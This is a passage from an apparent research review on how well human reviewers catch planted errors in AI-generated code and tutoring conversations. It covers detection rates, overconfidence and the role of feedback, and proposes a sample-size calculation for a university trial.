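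*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on error detection. In the study, 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

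Questionnaires can therefore be a misleading way to judge oversight, since a tutor who feels competent may still miss most errors. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough in the task where they caught the error. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

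Feedback may have helped people catch hidden errors. They caught 28% in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing how their solutions had performed. There was no group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. A visible failure may also have briefly made people more alert. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

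Feedback, which is part of mastery in the five-part model, has the best support here for improving detection. This is consistent with the later factory programme, in which operators who learned from fixing faults reported no change in motivation. Good oversight work may therefore improve detection more by informing people than by making the job enjoyable. Boredom could still matter over months, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show that.

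A university could test this by planting errors in the conversations that tutors review and showing only some tutors how their comments changed the assistant, but one course would be too small. With one planted error per tutor each week for twelve weeks, eight tutors would see 96. Even if tutors did not differ in skill, the difference between the groups would have to be nearly 30 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The errors would also have to be ones that everybody recognises as wrong, such as a false statement about statistics, because the tutors could not yet agree on when a hint reveals too much.
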